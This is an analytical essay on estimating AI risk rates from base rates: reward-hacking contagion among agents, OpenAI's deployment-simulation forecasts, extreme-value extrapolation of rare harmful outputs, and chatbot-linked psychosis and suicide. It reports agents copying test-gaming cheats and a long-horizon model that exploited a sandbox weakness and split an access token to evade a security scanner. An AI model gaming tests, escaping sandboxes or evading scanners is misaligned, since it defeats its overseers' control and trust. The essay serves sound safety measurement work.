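Experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher decides what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't complete as specified.

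Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated, although none had seen another agent cheat. A line in a shared prompt can therefore make many agents misbehave at once, even if they have no contact with each other. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer measure of copying. Increasing that number from zero to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% in the model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% in an older model,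 GPT-4.1.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code where other agents could see it, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. A company that counted only accepted cheats would miss the influence of the rejected ones on other agents.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The initial 11% was about 21 of the 191 agents in each network whose behaviour Vaid hadn't fixed in advance. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these early cheats must have started some other way. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest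 teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record, so the early cheating may have come from the difficulty of the problem, which all the agents shared.

On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated, despite the planted cheater. Cheating neighbours were more common where the problem encouraged cheating, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may be due to which problem the agents had.

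The compound Poisson model can include copying. Suppose each cheat leads, on average, to c further cheats by agents that copy it directly, that each of those does the same, and that the number of direct copies follows a Poisson distribution. If c is below 1 and there are plenty of agents, then:

average cluster size = 1 / (1 − c)

φ = 1 / (1 − c)²

With c = 0.5, each original cheat produces a cluster of two on average, and φ is 4. With c = 0.9, the average cluster is ten and φ is 100. If c reaches 1 or more, a cluster can keep growing until no agents are left to join it. So a modest increase in how readily agents copy each other can turn a system with a few scattered incidents into one with rare but very large outbreaks.

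The size of c depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the 95% upper bound on its cheating rate in that situation is about 3.5%. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, so they don't measure how often an outbreak would begin in ordinary use.

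These results show that a rate measured on isolated agents can be badly wrong for a team. A company would expect 70 cheats from 1,000 agents at the 7% rate for agents working alone. If those agents share a record that contains an accepted cheat, the number could be over 900 with no change to the model.

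## Predicting one language model's rate from another's

The obvious rate to borrow for a new language model is its predecessor's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well this works at OpenAI. They recorded how often four successive versions of GPT-5 misbehaved in ChatGPT and compared several ways of forecasting a new version's rates. They could check the forecasts against later real conversations, so the study shows actual values of the transfer factor, which analysts usually have to guess.

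### Replaying old conversations

Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with a random sample of real conversations with the old model. The researchers cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader (another language model with fixed instructions) checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

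The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

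This design meets several conditions for borrowing a rate. The definitions, the grader and the unit of exposure stay the same, and the mix of conversations is close to the real one. The model is also unlikely to recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to pick out tests, flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost all of the traditional tests.

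### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting GPT-5.4's rates. The simplest was to assume that GPT-5.2's real rates would carry over unchanged (f = 1).

The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. A model fails on these far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line for each category:

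ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β

They could fit it to only three earlier models, and they had prompts for only nine of the 20 categories. The third forecast came from the simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

Here are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation | GPT-5.2's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
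| Inventing facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. For a forecast p and k flagged replies out of N, the score is:

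loss = −[k × ln(p) + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower (better) loss than the unchanged previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The study therefore provides no evidence that simulation is better overall (p = 0.66).

Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate barely changes, the old rate is a nearly perfect prediction and a simulation mostly adds errors. The 8 out of 11 could be due to chance, since a method with even odds in each category would do at least that well with a probability of 11%. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, either.

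The overall result also depends heavily on one category. The loss gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation did badly on the most common one, inventing facts. Without that category, its average loss would have been lower than the previous rate's. The researchers registered their forecasts and tests in advance, but mistakenly recorded GPT-5.2's rate for inventing facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this and similar errors raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

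The simulation beat the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), though the researchers don't treat this as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The simulation was also better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, it got the direction right for 12 of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 in these categories, while the prompts got 7 right.

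### How far rates move between versions

The real rates show how risky it is to assume that f = 1. GPT-5.2's rate was within a factor of two of GPT-5.4's in 13 of the 20 categories, and at worst it was off by a factor of about 5. The simulation's estimate was within a factor of two in 15 categories, but at worst it was off by a factor of 21.

In the coding agent example, two incidents where the old rate predicts 0.1 remain surprising unless f is at least 3.6. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, only the rate for extremism rose by more than that factor. If disasters with coding agents varied between versions as these behaviours do, the company would have good reason to worry about its new agent. But that is another transfer assumption, and the rate for extremism had earlier risen 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although such low rates are based on few cases.

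Newer versions weren't reliably safer either. The rate for hate went from 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5 to 38, 18 and then 39 in its successors. An analyst who extended the trend from two consecutive versions would have predicted the wrong direction for the next.

For a typical category, rates varied more between weeks of a single version's deployment than between one version and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

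### The failure to predict calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so there was no GPT-5 rate to borrow. According to the researchers, an automated search of simulated replies would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release.

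For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. For 100,000 replies, λ is therefore 1.7 and k is 35. The Poisson probability of 35 or more cases is less than 1 in 10^32.

The forecast was uncertain too, because a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in a simulation of about 200,000 conversations amounts to only about three cases. By Garwood's method, the upper limit for three observed cases is 8.77 cases, or 4.4 per 100,000. That is still an eighth of the real rate, so chance can't explain the gap. The old rate of 11.0 was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2.

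GPT-5.4 produced both rates, and most of the forecast's error came from the simulation. An analyst who trusted the forecast might wrongly conclude that the model had become 21 times worse after release.

Williams and colleagues showed this by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users. This splits the error in two:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

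The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from an unfaithful test environment. In the second factor, only the conversations differ. If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because web pages and files change and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones picked the wrong one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original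 session, the code and records of past tool use, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

One remedy is to compare two simulations, since they should share many of the same errors. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was, but it still predicts a fall when the rate rose.

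OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to forecast about the same amount of harmful content from GPT-5.6 as from GPT-5.5, with significant changes in only two categories. The test was lenient, since it would flag up to a tenth of unchanged categories by chance. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

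Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. An error of 2.4 times is small enough to separate common behaviours from rare ones, but too large to detect a doubling in a behaviour's rate.

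### Harms too rare to appear

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no *new* kind of misbehaviour in more than 0.003% of replies. They assumed their search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each.

An expected count of 20 meets this requirement because the Poisson probability of nine or fewer is then 0.5%. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000, but only for a single kind of behaviour and a search that never misses a case.

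The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The significance of this result depends on whether ten cases are always enough, and the only evidence that they are is the search's success with calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

The 20 tracked behaviours occurred between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 replies, but much rarer failures could still matter. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million will probably miss it, yet a billion real conversations would produce about 100 catastrophes. A flagged reply also may not have harmed anybody. The study therefore can't show how well rates carry over for severe harms, which may depend on unusual users or long chains of events that a single regenerated reply wouldn't capture.

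### Extrapolating from near misses

A model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request today and answer the same request tomorrow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to learn from tests that produced no failures. For each prompt, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with p = 0.001 will probably look harmless in a single trial, but it is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour than one with p = 0.000001.

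They then used *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It is also used to estimate the height of floods that nobody has yet seen. The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the analyst sets S to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts the answer back to a probability:

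ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1%. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.0 and −1.5, so making the prompt ten times rarer adds 0.5 to the score. If this linear trend continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 6.6%, one in 100,000 above 19%, and one in a million above 37%.

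The same approach can predict the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts receives one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≈ 1 − e^(−Σpᵢ)

The approximation holds when each pᵢ is small. The sum Σpᵢ is the expected count, λ, so this is the Poisson formula again, with a rate that comes from near misses instead of failures. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

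The forecast assumes a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and a straight line is correct for only one of them, the *Gumbel* type. If the true tail curves upwards, the forecast will be too low.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, mostly when the probabilities were tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

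These experiments favoured the method because the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways.

### Later tests of the extrapolation

The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

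The paper traces the errors to three sources. A line fitted to only ten scores is noisy, which tends to make forecasts too high. The tail may curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

In one of their experiments, users tried to trick a model into revealing a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the optimised ones. A better curve can't solve this problem, which also arises when reactor software hasn't been tested on a class of emergency.

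Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, got more encouraging results. They estimated the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one chosen sentence, for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

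In another of their results, one model had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after an innocuous rewording. A test that included only the first version would miss nearly all of the risk.

Evidence on the shape of the tail is mixed. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared two versions of a model. A pilot with 2,000 prompts appeared to show a large difference in tail shape, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000. On a suitable scale, the tails of the toxicity scores looked close to the Gumbel type, which is mildly reassuring. But the pilot was misleading even though it used the top 100 scores, so a line fitted through ten scores deserves little trust unless other evidence supports it.

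Other researchers measure rare failures by steering a search towards them, then correcting for how much the steering raises their frequency. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do this with artificially generated prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use, so an analyst borrowing such a rate would still need a factor to convert it from artificial prompts to real ones.

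### A model that kept trying

A new model can also fail in ways that its predecessors lacked the ability or persistence to attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, which staff noticed only during limited, monitored use.

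In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, found one, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

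The earlier models' clean record didn't predict this failure well, because those models had stopped before reaching the point where it could happen. Replaying their conversations one reply at a time probably wouldn't have revealed it, since the later model needed many attempts. Measuring exposure in hours instead of runs would account for the later model's extra time, but not for its greater persistence.

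OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The replays can check known failures, but they are a selected sample and can't give a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. It didn't publish the number of sessions or hours, so outsiders can't use that result to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

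## Chatbot users measured against the general population

A count of a model's bad replies doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Families and journalists have linked chatbots to suicides and to *psychosis*, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes lawsuits over the suicides of a 14-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI companion chatbot and a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT for several hours a day. It also mentions seven complaints to a US agency alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

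Sceptics reply that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and that some of them would have become psychotic or killed themselves anyway. They are borrowing the general population's rate and setting f = 1.

### Masley's calculation

In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense when you look* (June 2025), the blogger Andy Masley used rates in the general population to estimate how many chatbot users are prone to religious delusions. Masley started from the 24 million people worldwide with schizophrenia and the 40 million with bipolar disorder, and used published estimates to calculate that 12 to 18 million of them have religious delusions. The higher figure is 1 in 444 of the world's population. At that rate, roughly 2.25 million of the billion or so people who use chatbots every week should be prone to religious delusions. Masley assumed that 10,000 users, or 1 in 100,000,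 believed a chatbot was God, and concluded that this was not surprising.

Masley also noted that stories about AI delusions multiplied in April and May 2025, around the time ChatGPT's weekly users doubled. This is a fair point and an example of the denominator problem, since more users can produce more stories even if the rate of delusions stays the same.

The main calculation is weaker. Masley calls the numbers very rough, and the 10,000 comes from a headline about "tens of thousands" of users, not from a count. Critics on the online forum LessWrong objected that using this figure assumes the conclusion, because chatbots might be reinforcing the delusions of all 2.25 million people.

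The 2.25 million is the number of users who are prone to religious delusions. It doesn't estimate how many would have come to believe in a divine chatbot without a chatbot's encouragement, so it isn't an expected count either. Any count below 2.25 million would therefore look unsurprising, even if chatbots had caused every case. Masley is right that 10,000 cases among a billion users wouldn't prove harm, but they wouldn't rule it out.

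Masley also points out that thousands of people must have delusions about YouTube, and nobody blames YouTube. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that chatbots are different because they tend to agree with users and act as companions. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia in the user increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, which in turn increased the user's. But a language model played the user as well as the chatbot, so the simulations show how the harm could happen but don't measure how often it does.

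### Psychosis or something milder

An international analysis put the rate of new psychotic disorders at 26.6 per 100,000 person-years, and other estimates are as high as 50. At those rates, a billion chatbot users would have between 266,000 and 500,000 new cases a year. In a LessWrong discussion, a psychiatry trainee cited rates like these as grounds for deep scepticism. The trainee had also not heard of colleagues at two British hospitals blaming any patient's psychosis on a chatbot.

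Another commenter replied that acute psychosis was the wrong reference class, because most of the worrying stories involve people whose reasoning has deteriorated, often about one subject, and who would never see a psychiatrist about it. A psychiatry resident who had mostly been sceptical accepted part of this in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Folie à Machine*, writing that the usual examples aren't patients one would expect to meet in a clinic. Psychiatrists call the kind of belief these people hold an *over-valued idea*, which is held deeply and out of proportion to the evidence but falls short of a delusion.

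The base rate depends heavily on the class chosen. In a Dutch survey of 7,076 people, 1.5% met the criteria for a psychotic disorder, but 17.5% had some psychotic or psychosis-like symptom. I think the commenter was right about the class, but an analyst has no base rate to borrow for it, because nobody records how many people develop an over-valued idea each year.

### A survey of blog readers

Psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to measure the rate of AI psychosis among chatbot users directly for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it, without revealing the topic beforehand. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends, which he assumed came to 150 people per reader. The 4,156 readers who answered would then have 623,400 people close to them, and they reported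 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for about a year, Alexander treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Readers described 66 of the cases clearly enough to classify. Six didn't seem psychotic at all, and Alexander sorted the other 60 as follows:

| Description | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
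| No known risk factor, and developed odd beliefs but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, fits the strictest definition of AI psychosis. That gives the lower estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

To check the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the readers had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess for the number of people close to each reader. But people know their friends' names, and they may not know about their friends' delusions. Mistaken or joking answers could also matter, because only 1.7% of readers reported a case. If 1 in 200 readers had said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would account for more than a quarter of the positive answers.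 Most of the readers who said yes could describe a case, though, so this error is probably not large.

The yearly rate depends on how far back readers were thinking. If they included everything since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the rate would be less than half as high. The strict estimate also comes from just six cases, and Garwood's method gives a range of 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000. Alexander offers both numbers only as orders of magnitude, which seems right.

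Neither number measures how many people fell ill *because* of a chatbot. If chatbots caused all the strict cases, and none of those people would otherwise have become psychotic, the rate of new psychotic disorders would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, or by about 4%.

### Suicides among 800 million users

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The American suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000. At that rate, about 114,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year, and at half that rate, about 57,000 would.

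Suppose journalists and lawyers have found 30 suicides in which a chatbot seems to have played a part. Comparing 30 with 114,000 would be meaningless because the 30 are only the deaths that somebody connected with a chatbot, while the 114,000 are suicides of every kind. The comparison would make ChatGPT's users look almost immune to suicide. An analyst can't fix this by borrowing a rate of chatbot-related suicides from people who don't use chatbots, because that rate is zero by definition and a single case would seem to prove harm.

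Even a complete count of users' suicides might not show whether chatbots cause any. If chatbots caused 1,000 suicides a year, they would raise the expected total of 114,000 by 0.9%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise, since the standard deviation of a Poisson count that large is only 337. But a 1% error in the borrowed rate would change the expected total by 1,140, and suicide rates vary far more than that between countries and age groups. Dohnány and colleagues also mention that some users report fewer suicidal thoughts, so chatbots may prevent some suicides, and the total would show only the net effect.

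Transcripts from a particular case may still be strong evidence about that case. A court that reads months of conversations doesn't need to know the suicide rate among other users to judge whether a chatbot encouraged someone to die.

### Signs of distress in conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives much larger numbers. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, for 800 million users, these percentages equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

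Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years could count towards the 0.07% in every week that they mention their symptoms. Comparing that figure with rates in the general population can make ChatGPT's users look either healthier or sicker than average, depending on the rate chosen. About 0.4% of people have an ongoing psychotic illness at any one time, which is about six times the ChatGPT figure. But only about 0.0005% of people develop a *new* psychotic disorder in a given week, and the ChatGPT figure is about 140 times that.

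The suicide figure has the same problem. About 5.2% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a year. If each of them told ChatGPT about those thoughts in one week of the year, the average weekly figure would be 0.1%, and if each did so in three weeks, it would be 0.3%. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% lies between the two.

False alarms could inflate both figures. OpenAI explains that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 70% of the 0.07% figure. OpenAI also says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

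### Six blood clots

In April 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's covid-19 vaccine while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe blood clot. Americans had by then received more than 6.8 million doses, according to *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021). All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

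The next day, Tom Shimabukuro of the CDC presented the expected count to the agency's vaccine advisers. Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, took the background rate of these brain clots to be between 0.5 and 2 per 100,000 people a year. Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses. The calculation allowed each of them half of a 41-day period, or 20.5 days. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, the expected count is:

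λ = (1 / 100,000) × 1,402,712 × (20.5 / 365) = 0.79

The other rates give these results, with the Poisson probability of six or more cases:

| Background rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.0004% |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 0.6% |
| 2.64 | 2.08 | 2% |

The last rate is Johnson & Johnson's figure for women aged 18 to 34, reported in Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021). Six cases look suspicious even at that rate, and the true rate would have to be above 3.3 for the p-value to exceed 5%. The analysis was "relatively crude", as Shimabukuro said, because at least one of the six women was 18, too young for the age group used in the expected count. The result also depends on the choice of group. Among everyone who had received the vaccine, the CDC's rates predict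 between 1.9 and 7.7 clots, so six would have been unremarkable at the higher rates.

The low platelet counts made the evidence much stronger. Brain clots don't usually come with low platelets, so the expected number of cases with both was far lower than any in the table. European regulators had already found a possible link between the same combination and AstraZeneca's vaccine, so American officials hadn't invented the definition to fit their own six cases. The timing was also consistent with a link, since symptoms started 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

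The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines provided a second comparison, because the same reporting system had received no reports of the combination after 182 million doses of them. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for 3.6% of the doses of all three. If all three had carried the same risk per dose, the chance that all six cases would follow Johnson & Johnson doses, under the conditional test, would be 0.036^6, or less than 1 in 400 million. The three vaccines went to somewhat different people, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

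A smaller and better-controlled study would probably have missed the problem. The CDC also monitored a network of health systems with full medical records. Patients there had received about 113,000 Johnson & Johnson doses, with no cases. At the nationwide rate of 0.87 reported cases per million doses, the chance of no cases among that many doses was 91%. The network's records were more useful for checking diagnoses. Among 5.2 million doses of the other two vaccines, CDC (2021) found ten apparent brain clots and ruled out five, mostly because the clot was old or the patient had a head injury. None of the other five patients had low platelets.

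### Patients whose notes mention a chatbot

Hospital records suggest that delusions *about* AI, which hardly anyone had before 2022, don't work as a marker for psychosis caused by chatbots, though they might be the closest equivalent of low platelets. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the notes of patients with psychosis for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the results. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports 28 patients with AI psychosis and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of talking to an AI. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time, so a patient's belief that an AI controls the world is poor evidence that a chatbot caused it.

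The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 64% of these cases, the chatbot seemed to have worsened symptoms the patient already had, and it rarely seemed to have started them. Of the 28, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. This fits the idea that people are most vulnerable as psychosis begins, but younger patients may simply be more likely both to use chatbots and to be in a first episode.

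Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. The period after the release makes up 57% of the study, so an even spread over time would put 16 cases there. But ChatGPT also gained most of its users after that date, which could explain the difference.

Danish researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025. They found 38 for whom chatbot use might have been harmful, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots in ways that might help them. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that this is probably partly because staff learned more about chatbots. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of such cases,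 since nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots.

Dividing 38 by 53,974, or 28 by 215,712, gives the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians blamed or suspected a chatbot in their notes. Neither figure is a risk per user, because the hospitals don't know how many of their patients used chatbots or how many users never became patients.

### What a chatbot study would need

A study that could test the base-rate argument would count all new cases of psychosis among users and among similar people who don't use chatbots, whatever anyone thought the cause was. Let R be the rate among users divided by the rate among the others. With two groups of equal size, a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of cases needed in the comparison group is roughly:

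6.2 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

Dividing by 26.6 per 100,000 gives the size of each group:

| Effect of chatbots on new psychosis | Cases needed in the comparison group | Person-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 19 | 70,000 |
| Adds 1 case per 10,000 users a year | 104 | 390,000 |
| Adds 1 case per 100,000 users a year | 8,900 | 34 million |

The last two rows use Alexander's two estimates and assume that the chatbot caused a new psychosis in every case. Detecting a 10% increase in suicide from the American rate would require following about 9 million people in each group for a year.

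National health registers could detect a doubling, and perhaps the middle effect. They probably couldn't detect the smallest, a 4% increase, even with enough people, because other differences between chatbot users and the general population would hide it. Young adults at risk of psychosis are more likely than others to turn to chatbots for emotional support, so users could have a higher rate of psychosis for that reason alone. Comparing today's rate with the rate before chatbots doesn't solve this, because the rate was already rising. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) reports that in a study of 12 million people in Ontario, new psychotic disorders among 14- to 20-year-olds rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023. That is about 1.8% a year, so two years of the existing trend would look like a 4% effect.

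A *self-controlled* study avoids comparing different people. Researchers would collect patients with new psychosis and ask whether it began during a spell of heavy chatbot use more often than chance would predict. If heavy use takes up a share q of the patients' time and multiplies their risk by R, the share of cases that begin during it is:

qR / (qR + 1 − q)

With q = 10% and R = 2, this is 18% instead of 10%, and a study of about 100 patients would detect the difference 80% of the time. The patients would have to share their chat histories, and researchers would have to include patients whose illness nobody had linked to a chatbot.

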